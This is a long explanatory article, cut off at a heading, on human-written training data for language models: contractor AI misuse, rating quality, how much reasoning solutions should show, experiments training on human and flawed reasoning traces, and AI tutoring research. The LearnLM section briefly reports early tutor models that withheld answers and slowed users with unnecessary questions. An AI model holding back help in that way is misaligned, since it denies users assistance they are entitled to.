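An internal document tells reviewers of contractors' work not to use AI detection tools, which it calls unreliable, or to use AI themselves, including grammar checkers. They should "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". Signs of AI use include repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and work finished very quickly. Reviewers must not explain their suspicions to the contractor, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

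Even a fairly accurate detector of AI-written text can be wrong about most of the people it flags if cheating is rare. Suppose it flags 90% of AI-written answers and 9% of human ones, and that 1% of answers are AI-written. Only about 9% of the flagged answers would be AI-written, so a company that dismissed everyone flagged would mostly dismiss honest people. If 30% of answers were AI-written, about 81% of the flagged answers would be. A company therefore needs a good idea of how common cheating is before it can know how far to trust the detector.

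Human reviewers have the same difficulty identifying AI-written work. Contractors post examples in Slack channels and ask whether AI wrote them, and one contractor said that "usually the answer is yes". No one in the channels can confirm that answer, and honest writers who have learned the chatbot style may be wrongly suspected of using AI.

Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors Cox interviewed, told him that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects. The company said it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse, and that when it confirms contractors have broken the rule, "we immediately remove them from the project".

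Cox also spoke to a contractor who has worked for various AI companies. This person sometimes deliberately chose the worst available output, and at other times chose at random. The contractor was unsure how much this mattered, because hundreds of others were rating outputs too. In a group of 100 people who judge similar pairs, one who always picks the worse answer roughly cancels out one careful colleague. Hidden test items could expose such a person quickly if one answer in each test pair was clearly better. A person who chose badly only occasionally would be harder to catch.

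These accounts are good evidence that some contractors use AI against the rules and that companies dismiss people for it, but they don't show what share of the data is affected. One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught", which could mean 1% or 10%. The number caught also depends on how hard reviewers look and excludes everyone they missed. A dismissed contractor's work may or may not have already gone into a training set. To estimate the share, a company would have to take a random sample of accepted work and determine who wrote it from evidence other than its style, such as a recording of the writer's keystrokes.

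### Pay, time limits and unclear instructions

Paying a flat fee per task can discourage careful work. Suppose a doctor gets $40 for each demonstration and needs half an hour to write one, so she earns $80 an hour. If she spends another 20 minutes checking her calculation and looking up follow-up tests, her rate falls to $48. Hourly pay removes this penalty, but a time limit on each task can bring it back.

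The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* presents a survey of 160 US data workers that the union conducted with TechEquity. Of the workers who had an estimated time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Their median pay was $15 an hour. About two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time without tasks.

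The publisher is a union that campaigns for these workers' right to organize, so it has reason to draw attention to poor conditions. The survey is also small and records what workers said about their conditions, not how many mistakes they made. The typical respondent earned $15 an hour and probably does different work from the doctors and lawyers whom Mercor pays an average of $86. The complaint about time is still believable for experts, because the five-minute guideline for Humanity's Last Exam gave its reviewers similarly little time.

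Experts can also disagree because the instructions are unclear. Suppose the guidelines don't say when an answer should state its assumptions. One doctor rejects an answer to the nurse because it doesn't mention family history, while another accepts it because the calculation is right. Both have followed the guidelines, but if they disagreed like this across many answers, their kappa would be low. Hiring better doctors would not raise it much, but adding the missing instruction probably would.

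## How much reasoning a written solution should show

The two doctors who disagreed about family history needed a rule for how much reasoning an answer must show. "Explain your reasoning in depth" would not have settled the matter, since each could still decide for herself what counts as deep. A reviewer can check these four conditions more easily:

1. Every step follows from the prompt, an earlier step or a fact that the answer states.
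2. The answer names the assumptions that would change the result if they were false.
3. It gives a reason for rejecting the most tempting wrong answer.
4. It checks the result in a way that could expose a mistake.

### Applying the conditions to the nurse's question

The strong answer to the nurse meets the first condition because each step of its calculation follows from the figures in her message. It only partly meets the second, because it mentions family history but assumes, without saying so, that the test is as accurate for patients like hers as it was in the studies that evaluated it.

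The answer fails the third condition because it doesn't explain why the chance isn't 90%. One more sentence would fix this by explaining that 90% is the share of ill people who test positive, while the nurse wants to know what share of people who test positive are ill.

It also has no check. The doctor could add one by working with odds. Before the test, the odds that the patient is ill are 1 to 99. A positive result is ten times as likely in an ill person (90%) as in a healthy one (9%), so

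$$\frac{1}{99}\times\frac{0.90}{0.09}=\frac{10}{99}$$

Odds of 10 to 99 are a 10 in 109 chance, or 9.2%, which matches 9 out of about 98. Repeating the original calculation would be a weaker check, because someone who confused two rates once may well do so again.

For some artificial problems, a program can test the first condition exactly. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses iGSM, a collection of computer-generated word problems in which the generator records how each quantity depends on the others. The program checks that a solution defines each quantity before using it, calculates it from the right inputs, makes no arithmetic errors and ends with the quantity the question asks for. In one example, two quantities both equal 21, and a solution that uses the wrong one fails the check even though all its numbers are right. The weak answer to the nurse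 makes the same kind of error when it presents the test's false-positive rate as the reason for the patient's 9% chance.

None of the four conditions concerns length. *What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?* (2026) reviews conflicting studies and concludes that neither the presence of reasoning nor its length is a good enough guide to the value of training data. Long texts can contain steps that contribute nothing, and *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) reports that cutting whole stretches out of reasoning traces can make training on them more effective. How many valid steps to spell out also depends on what the reader already knows.

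### Why experts leave steps out

Experts often omit steps without noticing. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching junior doctors to perform a colonoscopy. Their department regarded all three as outstanding teachers, and the researchers told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. The researchers then compared what the surgeons said with a checklist of steps and decisions, such as judging how hard they could push without causing harm. The most thorough surgeon mentioned 61% of the steps, explained how to carry out 50%, and described 43% of the decisions. The other two described 38% and 25% of the decisions.

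Sullivan and colleagues attribute the gaps to automated knowledge. After years of practice, the steps of a task merge and an expert performs them without conscious attention, so she has trouble reporting them even when she is willing to.

The checklist in that study came from interviews with the same three surgeons, so it may have reflected their own habits. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes a study that brought in three additional surgeons to help establish the list. While teaching cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening of the airway through the neck, experts left out an average of 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. Yates, Feldon and Clark, in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, give a general figure of about 70% for the decisions experts omit when describing a complex task.

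Both surgical studies recorded only three teachers, and a surgeon who talks while operating can't revise. The 70% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much a doctor leaves out of a written answer, though it suggests that asking her to be thorough won't be enough.

An expert may also leave out a step that she could easily describe, because she doesn't realize that anyone needs it. The education researchers Mitchell Nathan and Anthony Petrosino named this the expert blind spot. In a 2003 study of trainee teachers, they found that those who knew more mathematics were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can solve word problems. In fact, many students could solve word problems before they could solve the matching equations. A doctor with the same blind spot might write "by Bayes' theorem, about 9%" and consider the explanation complete.

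### How interviews and reviewers' questions recover steps

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for getting experts to describe what they do and decide. According to *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques*, researchers observe experts at work, record them thinking aloud, and interview them about critical incidents. They also use cued recall, in which an interviewer asks probing questions about a task the expert has done. Sullivan and colleagues used cued recall after reviewing the films of their surgeons.

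The questions matter because an unprompted expert tends to repeat the same omissions. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* has interviewers go through an operation step by step and ask for missing information, examples of good and bad performance, and errors the surgeon has made or seen. In the cricothyrotomy study, prompting raised the average share of steps that experts described from 44% to 66%. Prompted experts still left out about a third of the steps on average, which is a good reason to interview several people. In studies covered by *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, several experts were interviewed and their accounts were then reconciled into one agreed list.

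Teaching based on such interviews works better than experts' unaided explanations. *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* finds that the advantage comes mainly from the more specific content the interviews produce, and less from how designers present it.

A full analysis takes too long for ordinary demonstrations. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours on theirs and cite an estimate of 30 to 35 hours of work for each hour of expertise. A reviewer who asks a few similar questions can recover some of the missing steps in minutes.

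| Reviewer's question | What the doctor might add |
|---|---|
| Where does the 89 come from? | It is 9% of the 990 healthy people. |
| Why isn't the answer 90%? | That is the share of ill people who test positive. |
| What would change your answer? | Symptoms or a family history would raise the starting figure of 1%. |
| How could you catch a mistake? | Work it out again using odds. |

The reviewer should check these additions too. *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education* warns that clinicians may fill gaps in their memory with faulty assumptions when they explain a procedure. A doctor who reached 9% by habit could invent a plausible but wrong reason when asked.

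### Du and colleagues' experiment with human-written reasoning

If missing steps were the main weakness of human-written solutions as training data, people could improve them by writing down much more of their thinking. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, tried this with 50 competition mathematics problems. They wanted to know whether a few examples could turn a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, into a reasoning model. They counted it as one if it clearly outscored Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a much larger model that does not produce long reasoning.

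The writers were volunteers who had competed in mathematics and were now students, professors and engineers. The researchers asked them to document their thinking in great detail and not to imitate reasoning models. The solutions went through four versions:

1. The volunteers wrote comprehensive solutions, often with more explanation than a textbook gives.
2. The solutions gained labeled phases, including "But wait..." where the writer had hit an obstacle.
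3. A new section near the start tried special cases or a much simpler version of the problem.
4. The steps now appeared in the order in which someone might discover them. People usually write up a solution after they have found it, and often put the conclusion before its support.

For comparison, the researchers had the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview solve the same problems 512 times each. For each problem, they kept one correct solution of roughly 3,000 tokens, so that length would not give the model's solutions a large advantage. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B separately on each set and tested both resulting models on 256 problems from recent competitions, with 64 attempts at each problem. The table gives the average accuracy of a single attempt and the accuracy of the most common answer among the 64.

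| Model and training data | Average tokens per solution | Single attempt | Majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, 50 QwQ traces | 3,444 | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, human version 1 | 2,679 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, human version 2 | 2,840 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, human version 3 | 3,088 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, human version 4 | 3,171 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, version 4 after a model's edits | 1,367 | 10.0% | 15.6% |
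| Qwen2.5-32B, no training, 20 QwQ traces in the prompt | – | 5.4% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | – | 11.7% | 16.1% |

Twenty of the QwQ traces were enough to beat the larger model, with a score of 17.1% on a single attempt. When Qwen2.5-32B only saw sample traces in its prompt, all four human versions left its performance about the same or slightly lower. Three rounds of refinement didn't help either, and the first version scored highest.

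The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the training settings may explain part of it. Du and colleagues chose the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, by testing it on the QwQ traces, then used the same rate for every dataset. With a rate ten times higher or lower, the score from the QwQ traces fell to 6.5% or 8.5%. The human-written solutions might have done better with settings chosen for them.

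### Why the human-written solutions failed

Du and colleagues suspect that inconsistent style was part of the problem. Several people wrote the solutions, each in their own way, and 50 such varied examples may be too few for a model to learn a common pattern. Their evidence is that scores rose after a model's edits made the structure of the solutions more uniform.

But uniform style can't be enough. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-32B on thousands of solutions by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which writes consistently but does not produce long reasoning like QwQ's. The result was 11% to 12%, about the same as the larger model. Having one volunteer write all 50 solutions would have tested more directly whether differences between writers hurt the results.

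Phrases typical of reasoning models, such as "but wait", don't explain the gap either. Removing the ten that QwQ used most often hardly changed the score, which makes it less surprising that adding such phrases to the human solutions didn't help.

In the later paper *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) also found that training directly on experts' solutions can fail, but they attribute the failure to other causes. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on people's solutions to 417 competition problems, each of which the model had failed 32 times. The model then scored lower on new problems than it had before fine-tuning. They blame the solutions' lack of backtracking and self-correction, and steps that the writers skipped because a human reader could supply them. One geometry solution, for example, never shows why a certain angle is acute.

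As a remedy, Mendes and colleagues have a copy of the model read the expert's solution and write a fuller version in its own words. This can introduce a new fault, which they call a rationalization shortcut: because the copy has already seen the expert's results, it may reach one of them without a valid argument. In one case it dropped the irrational part of a number to get the right answer. They therefore changed the training objective to steer the model away from text that a version shown only the key results would be likely to produce.

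With fewer than 1,000 expert solutions, the full method raised the chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts by up to 31%. Giving the model only the final answer and asking it to explain how to get there made it worse, so the expert's steps were useful, although they were hard to learn from in their original form.

Skipped steps are a less convincing explanation for Du and colleagues' result, because their volunteers wrote thousands of tokens per solution and tried to record everything. But the surgeons also tried to record everything, and they still left out most of their decisions.

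Wording matters even when the content stays the same. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, had a model paraphrase human-written solutions without adding details. Google's Gemma-2-9B scored 37% on a mathematics test after training on the paraphrases, compared with 30% after training on the originals. The researchers think the paraphrases were easier to learn from because their wording was more familiar to the model. This somewhat supports the idea that style was a problem for Du and colleagues, but the problem could have been unfamiliar style rather than differences between writers.

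Researchers also disagree about which problems to use. Du and colleagues found that QwQ's traces worked about equally well on easy, medium and hard problems. In *NaturalThoughts*, Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) got the best results from difficult questions whose traces used varied strategies, such as checking, backtracking and exploring alternatives. They used at least 1,000 examples from many subjects, so their result is probably the better guide for a large training set.

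### Step-level labels

An expert can judge a model's solution one step at a time instead of writing a full solution. The best-known early example is *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023. People labeled each step of a mathematical solution as correct, incorrect or neutral, and stopped at the first error. OpenAI collected about 800,000 of these labels on 75,000 solutions and trained a reward model to predict them.

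The researchers then had a model write many solutions to each test problem and had the reward model choose the best. It chose a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a reward model that had learned only from final answers. Someone labeling each step could also catch the false explanation in the weak answer to the nurse.

Labels from people are expensive, so researchers soon automated them. The Math-Shepherd method has a model continue the solution several times from a given step, and scores the step by how often the continuations reach the known answer. This works well for an arithmetic slip that ruins everything after it, but it would work badly for the false explanation of the 9%, since the continuations would keep reaching the right figure.

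Developers of some prominent reasoning models then trained them without step labels. Puduppully and colleagues note that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and proper format, and that training for Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 also relied largely on whether the final answer was correct. Those rewards take little effort to assign, but they don't ensure that the steps support the answer.

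*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) recommends checking whether a behavior goes along with correct answers before rewarding reasoning steps that show it. For instance, rewarding backtracking would be a mistake if it were no more common in correct solutions than in wrong ones, even though it looks careful.

### Training on flawed or unreadable reasoning

Several experiments suggest that reasoning can be good training data even when it is invalid. When Du and colleagues replaced the 50 correct QwQ traces with 50 that ended in a wrong answer, the single-attempt score was 21.2%, slightly above the 19.3% from the correct traces. Chandra and colleagues found that in mathematics and programming, models learned more from traces with wrong answers than from correct human-written solutions.

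A solution can reach a wrong final answer even when most of its reasoning is correct. Chandra and colleagues inspected ten wrong-answer traces from the model that wrote their training data and found only minor problems in six. They also found fundamental flaws in four of ten traces with correct answers. One of these four counted some combinations of courses twice but still arrived at the correct total of 9.

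They also tested how much bad reasoning a model can tolerate by training the small model Gemma-2-2B on mixtures of correct traces and traces full of invented formulas and false claims. Its accuracy fell from 23% with no flawed traces to 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% when half were, and 8% when all were. Training on correct human-written solutions gave 17%, so having a quarter of the traces flawed did slightly less harm than the unfamiliar wording of human solutions. On a harder arithmetic puzzle, correct traces gave 36% and wrong-answer traces gave 16%.

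Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, compared training on correct and incorrect reasoning traces while keeping every final answer correct. Each trace classified a question and then picked out the relevant facts from a text, so a program could check both steps. On a test about overlapping events, the small model Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.9% after training on incorrect traces and 52.9% after training on correct ones. On a set of real search queries, it scored 20.3% with incorrect traces and 26.3% with correct ones. Training on answers without traces gave 60.3% on the events test, so that task may need little written reasoning.

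Puduppully and colleagues went further and trained small models on reasoning that no one could follow. Some traces began with a block of scrambled tokens, and others belonged to a different problem. The training problems needed up to 15 operations, and some test problems needed more.

| Training traces | Accuracy at 15 operations | At 20 | At 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
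| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From another problem | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Traces from another problem did not help on these longer problems, where a model that always answered zero would score about 15%. Light scrambling did no harm, although none of the traces the model then wrote passed the validity check. Even with 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model did far better than with no trace. The scrambled block still contained the problem's names and numbers, and the rest of the trace was intact, so the model could apparently use the text even though a person could not follow it.

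### Reasoning that helps a model and reasoning that convinces a reader

These results are easier to understand if we separate two uses of reasoning text. It can help a model compute by giving it intermediate results to build on, which researchers can measure by how often the model then answers correctly. It can also justify an answer to a reader, who must be able to follow each step and see that it is valid. Training a model on text that helps it compute doesn't guarantee that the model's reasoning will justify its answers to a reader.

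Bhambri and colleagues found a conflict between making a model accurate and making its reasoning easy to understand. They fine-tuned models on traces from DeepSeek's R1, on summaries and explanations of those traces, and on their own short, rule-based traces. For most of the models, the original R1 traces gave the highest accuracy and the rule-based traces the lowest. The researchers then asked 100 people to rate the traces, 25 for each type. R1's traces scored 3.3 out of 5 for helping people understand the model's conclusion, compared with 4.5 for the summaries and 4.9 for the rule-based traces.

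Valid training data doesn't guarantee valid explanations either. Puduppully and colleagues trained one model only on valid traces. Among the problems it solved correctly, 0.5% of its traces were invalid for problems with 15 operations, and 31.6% were invalid for problems with 23. More than half of those invalid traces had no faults in form or arithmetic, so a reader could detect the error only by comparing the steps with the problem. The models were very small, and the rate could be quite different for large ones.

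A developer may reasonably accept a messy trace that reaches the right number when a mathematics problem has a known answer. The nurse can't check the 9% against a known answer, so she needs an explanation that helps her decide whether to trust it, explain it to her patient, and recognize when a family history would change it. An expert's worked solution is most useful for teaching a model to write that kind of explanation, even if another model's traces are better for teaching it to calculate.

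## What makes an answer teach well

An answer teaches a nurse if it leaves her able to do something new without having the answer in front of her. A correct answer gives her the right figure, about 9%, and a justified one also gives reasons that let her see why the figure is right. But she can follow every step, trust the answer, and still be unable to work out the next patient's chance of having the disease on her own. One way to test whether the answer taught her is to ask about a group where 10% of people have the disease and see whether she gets 53%.

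Developers don't always need answers of this kind. The nurse has an appointment at three o'clock and may only want to know what to say. Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* that companies train models to be "helpful", which can work against learning. A student who gets a homework answer straight away, for example, misses the practice. Teaching data therefore needs its own standards, most of which developers borrow from education research.

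### Standards from education research

Beginners usually learn more from studying worked examples than from solving every problem themselves. The psychologists John Sweller and Graham Cooper showed this effect in 1985 with algebra students. One group solved all the problems, while the other alternated between studying a worked solution and solving a similar problem. The second group got through the material faster and made fewer errors on similar test problems, but had no clear advantage on problems with a different structure. In 2023, Christina Barbieri and colleagues combined 55 mathematics studies and found an average benefit of 0.48 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 68th percentile.

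Sweller's explanation is that people can hold only a few things in mind at once, so a beginner searching for a method has little attention left to see why it works. The same idea, called cognitive load, is the basis for rules that writers should keep messages short, explain one step at a time and leave out irrelevant facts.

The benefit of worked examples reverses as learners improve. In 2001, Slava Kalyuga and colleagues compared worked examples with problem solving for training trade apprentices. The examples worked better at first, but with more experience the apprentices learned more by solving problems. A 2025 meta-analysis by Leonard Tetzlaff and colleagues found the same pattern across 60 experiments. Extra help raised beginners' results by about half a standard deviation and lowered those of advanced learners by about 0.4. A demonstration that explains every step can therefore help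 a beginner but hinder a more advanced reader.

Tutors can handle the change by removing steps gradually, which researchers call fading. Alexander Renkl and colleagues found in 2002 that fading helped students solve similar problems better than alternating full examples with full problems. For the medical test, a faded series might look like this:

| Share who have the disease | What the tutor shows, per 1,000 people | What the student works out |
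|---|---|---|
| 1% | The whole solution, ending in 9 out of about 98 | Nothing yet |
| 10% | 90 ill and 81 healthy people test positive | 90 out of 171, or 53% |
| 5% | 50 people are ill and 950 are healthy | 45 and about 86 positives, so 34% |
| 20% | Only the question | Every step, ending in 71% |

Another standard is to find out what the learner misunderstands and address it directly. Noah Schroeder and Aurelia Kucera reported in 2022 that texts that state a common misconception and explain why it is wrong improved learning by about 0.4 standard deviations compared with other materials. This supports asking experts to explain why the patient's chance isn't 90%.

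Many guidelines also tell tutors to prompt the student instead of giving the answer. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practiced mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without one, but scored 17% worse on an exam taken without it. A second chatbot gave hints that teachers had prepared and was told not to reveal answers. Its users did even better in practice and scored about the same on the exam as students who had practiced without a chatbot, so prompting prevented the harm but didn't produce a measurable gain.

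Worked examples help students learn, while ready-made answers do harm. This is probably because a student who has studied a worked example still has a similar problem to solve, whereas one who has a chatbot solve the homework has nothing left to practice on.

Benchmarks for AI tutors draw on much of this research. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) compares the criteria of four such benchmarks. Although their terms differ, all four assess whether the tutor responds to the student's particular difficulty and asks guiding questions. *CSTutorBench* (2026), which covers programming for grades 6 to 8, also requires vocabulary that a middle schooler can understand.

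### The same question for a patient and a student

The strong answer in the earlier example was for a nurse. If the patient herself asks what her positive result means, a good answer might be:

> This result means you need another test, not that you have the disease. Of every 11 people like you who get this result, about 10 are healthy and 1 has the disease. We can't tell yet which you are, so I'd like to book the next test today. Do you have any symptoms, or has anyone in your family had this? Is there anything you're especially worried about?

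Now suppose a statistics student has answered "90%, because the test catches 90% of cases". A good reply to the student is very different:

> You're right that 90% of ill people test positive, but the question is about a different group, everyone who tests positive. Out of 1,000 people, how many are ill, and how many of those test positive? How many are healthy, and how many of those test positive? Which group makes up most of the positive results?

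Both replies use numbers of people instead of percentages, a change that raised the share of people who solved such problems from about 4% to 24% in a 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs. But neither reply would suit the other reader. A frightened patient shouldn't have to calculate her chance of being ill, and a student who only hears "1 in 11" has no method for the next problem. A more advanced student might need only one line, such as "Predict what happens if 10% of people are ill, then check."

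### How Google's LearnLM team wrote its teaching rubric

Google's LearnLM project is a well-documented attempt to train a language model to teach. Jurenka and colleagues began with workshops in the UK for 60 learners, mainly university students, and 34 educators, mainly high-school teachers of science and mathematics. Educators complained about "wall-of-text" responses that ignored a learner's level. The researchers also interviewed six teachers and academics, whose advice included asking questions to uncover misunderstandings and not giving away solutions too early.

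The team combined this advice with published research and settled on five principles. Teachers then helped turn each principle into behavior that a rater could look for in a conversation. Modi, Veerubhotla and colleagues (2024), in *LearnLM*, published a revised rubric of 29 items that December, including these:

| Principle | What the rater checks |
|---|---|
| Encourage active learning | The tutor doesn't give away answers too quickly |
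| Manage cognitive load | Responses are a suitable length for the student |
| Deepen metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) | The tutor guides students to find their own mistakes |
| Stimulate curiosity | The tutor responds well if a student gets frustrated |
| Adapt to the learner | The tutor doesn't withhold information unproductively |

The first and last items conflict. Early versions of the model slowed users down and frustrated them with many unnecessary questions, so the team steered later versions away from this. Raters then scored the model higher on asking questions appropriately but lower on holding back answers.

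### How the team wrote tutoring dialogues

Jurenka and colleagues found only four open datasets of human tutoring, all with serious limitations, so they made their own demonstrations in several ways:

- They paid educators and learners to hold tutoring sessions by text chat.
- They had one model play the tutor and another the learner. If the learner model was about to make a mistake, the tutor model's prompt included that fact. Researchers filtered and edited the results.
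- They turned step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems into dialogues, with each tutor turn based on the next step.
- They worked with teachers to write "golden conversations". Each had a lesson, a short description of the learner and a list of behaviors to include, such as adjusting an explanation after feedback. A model suggested some of the text, which people then edited.

The real tutoring sessions were the least useful. They were uneven in quality and contained remarks such as "looks like our time is up". *TeachLM* (2025) attributes the problem to contractors who were only pretending to be students. Google trained the first version of its model on these sessions alone, but for the final version, LearnLM-Tutor, it left them out and gave the golden conversations double weight. The team found that human-written examples mostly taught style, such as when to encourage or pause,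 and that the more synthetic ones helped with substance, such as correcting mistakes.

Education experts compared LearnLM-Tutor with Gemini 1.0, which had a prompt telling it how to tutor. They preferred LearnLM-Tutor in four of five broad categories and had no preference on accuracy. On the detailed rubric, only two differences were statistically significant, and both were about drawing the student into the conversation.

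### Why the team switched to explicit teaching instructions

By December 2024, Modi and colleagues had given up on training a single ideal tutor, because good teaching varies too much between ages, subjects and cultures for one definition to work. Schools and software companies said they most needed a model that reliably followed a teacher's instructions, such as "do not give away the answer", even when a student tried to get around them. A separately tuned model also quickly fell behind newer general models.

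The team therefore began each training conversation with a different instruction describing how the tutor in that conversation behaves. The instruction had to be specific, because one that only asks for good teaching doesn't help predict the tutor's next words, so the model learns to ignore it. This also let Google mix teaching data with Gemini's other training data, because the model could learn to hold back answers only when told to. The team then added reinforcement learning based on human preferences, which improved instruction following much more than supervised fine-tuning did.

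To test the new model, also called LearnLM, education experts played students in 49 scenarios and other experts judged the conversations. On a scale of preference strength, the judges favored LearnLM by 31% over OpenAI's GPT-4o, 11% over Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13% over Gemini 1.5 Pro. The last comparison is the most informative because Google built LearnLM from Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the difference comes from the added training.

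Google later built these abilities into Gemini. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), from Google's LearnLM team, reports that experts preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro to rival models in 73% of match-ups, excluding ties. Google ran all these comparisons on its own models, but the judges didn't know which model was which.

### TutorBench

*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025), a test from Scale AI, gives each tutoring task its own rubric. It has 1,490 tasks in six subjects, including biology, calculus and statistics, at high-school and Advanced Placement level. The model must explain something again to a confused student, give feedback on a student's work, or offer a hint. More than half the tasks include an image, such as a page of handwritten working. The people who wrote the questions and the 15,220 rubric criteria had at least a bachelor's degree and experience of tutoring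 or working in the subject.

Critical criteria have a weight of 5 and others a weight of 1, while some serious faults have a weight of −5. The score for an answer is

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{sum of the weights of all criteria met}}{\text{sum of the positive weights}}$$

These made-up criteria follow the same format, for a hint to the statistics student:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explains that 90% describes ill people, not everyone who tests positive | 5 |
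| Asks a question that leads to the next step | 5 |
| Acknowledges what the student got right | 1 |
| Uses a concrete number of people | 1 |
| Gives the final answer | −5 |

The reply to the student above meets the first four criteria and scores 12 out of 12. A friendly, accurate explanation that contains no questions and ends with "so the answer is 9%" scores (5 + 1 + 1 − 5) / 12, or 17%, though it might be an excellent demonstration for the nurse.

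In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score on *TutorBench*, 55.7%, just ahead of GPT-5 with 55.3%. Models did worst at adapting an explanation to a student's confusion, averaging 47%. Muse Spark is first in Scale Labs' current ranking with 68.6%, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro with 56.6%. Most of the newer models listed score no higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the list includes no models from late 2026.

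These scores are low partly because Scale AI kept only tasks on which at least three of five leading models scored below 50%. As with Humanity's Last Exam, such a filter can also favor items with faulty criteria. But a newer test, *TutorCaseBench* (2026), suggests that tutoring really is hard for models. It uses case studies of students with learning and behavioral difficulties, and the best of 11 models met a criterion in only 55.8% of cases that required a written response. Models were better at picking a suitable strategy from a list than at writing a reply that applied it.

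### Rewarding a tutor for guiding

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor without human-written dialogues. Their 7-billion-parameter model talks to a simulated student, which is another language model. After each conversation, the student model tries to solve the problem, and judge models check whether the tutor guided it properly without giving away the solution. The reward is

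$$r = r_{\text{solve}} + \lambda\,(r_{\text{teach}} - 1)$$

Here *r*<sub>solve</sub> is the share of the student's attempts that are correct, *r*<sub>teach</sub> is 1 if the judges approve of the tutoring and 0 if they don't, and λ sets the penalty for bad tutoring.

Suppose a simulated student always solves the problem when the tutor reveals the answer, but only 70% of the time when the tutor just gives hints. With λ at 0, revealing the answer earns a reward of 1 and hinting earns 0.7, so training produces a tutor that reveals answers. With λ at 0.5, revealing the answer earns only 0.5, less than hinting. Raising λ makes the tutor guide more, but the student solves the problem less often.

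Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues report that their small tutoring model performed about as well as larger commercial models such as LearnLM. However, the reward covers only the problem under discussion, and a real student might solve that problem but fail the next. Real students also get bored, which the simulated student does not.

### Classroom trials

Google and the education company Eedi also tested LearnLM, Google's tutoring model, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025). After a wrong answer in mathematics, students received a written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat in which LearnLM wrote messages for a human tutor to approve or change. Tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's messages with almost no edits.

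| Support | Corrected the mistake | Solved the first problem of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with human supervision | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The last column is the better measure of learning, because students answered that question without help. LearnLM's lead of 5.5 percentage points over human tutors is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4. Human tutors rewrote the LearnLM messages they disliked, so the trial doesn't show how LearnLM would do alone. The most common reason for their edits, at 44.3%, was to change the pace before the student lost patience with further questions.

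*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by the LearnLM team and the organization Fab AI, reports a larger trial in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. For eight weeks, students in half the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature directly in about half their lessons. Their test scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than those of the other classes, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Of Gemini's messages, 76% contained guiding questions and only 2% gave direct solutions. But teachers planned the lessons and led class discussions, so the gain can't be attributed to Gemini alone. Stronger students also gained more, which suggests that the lessons didn't give beginners enough support.

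Stanford SCALE's *Homework helper or AI tutor* cites meta-analyses that found average gains of 0.29 to 0.37 standard deviations from tutoring. It says there is not yet comparable evidence for AI-led tutors.

In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) tested AI tutors without human supervision, outside classrooms. At Handshake AI, they gave 2,383 people an hour of AI tutoring, human tutoring or unrelated videos before a practice version of the GRE, a graduate admissions exam. AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did, and its average effect was statistically equivalent to human tutoring's. Results for the mathematics section alone also showed equivalence, but those for the verbal section did not.

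### Whether raters' approval predicts learning

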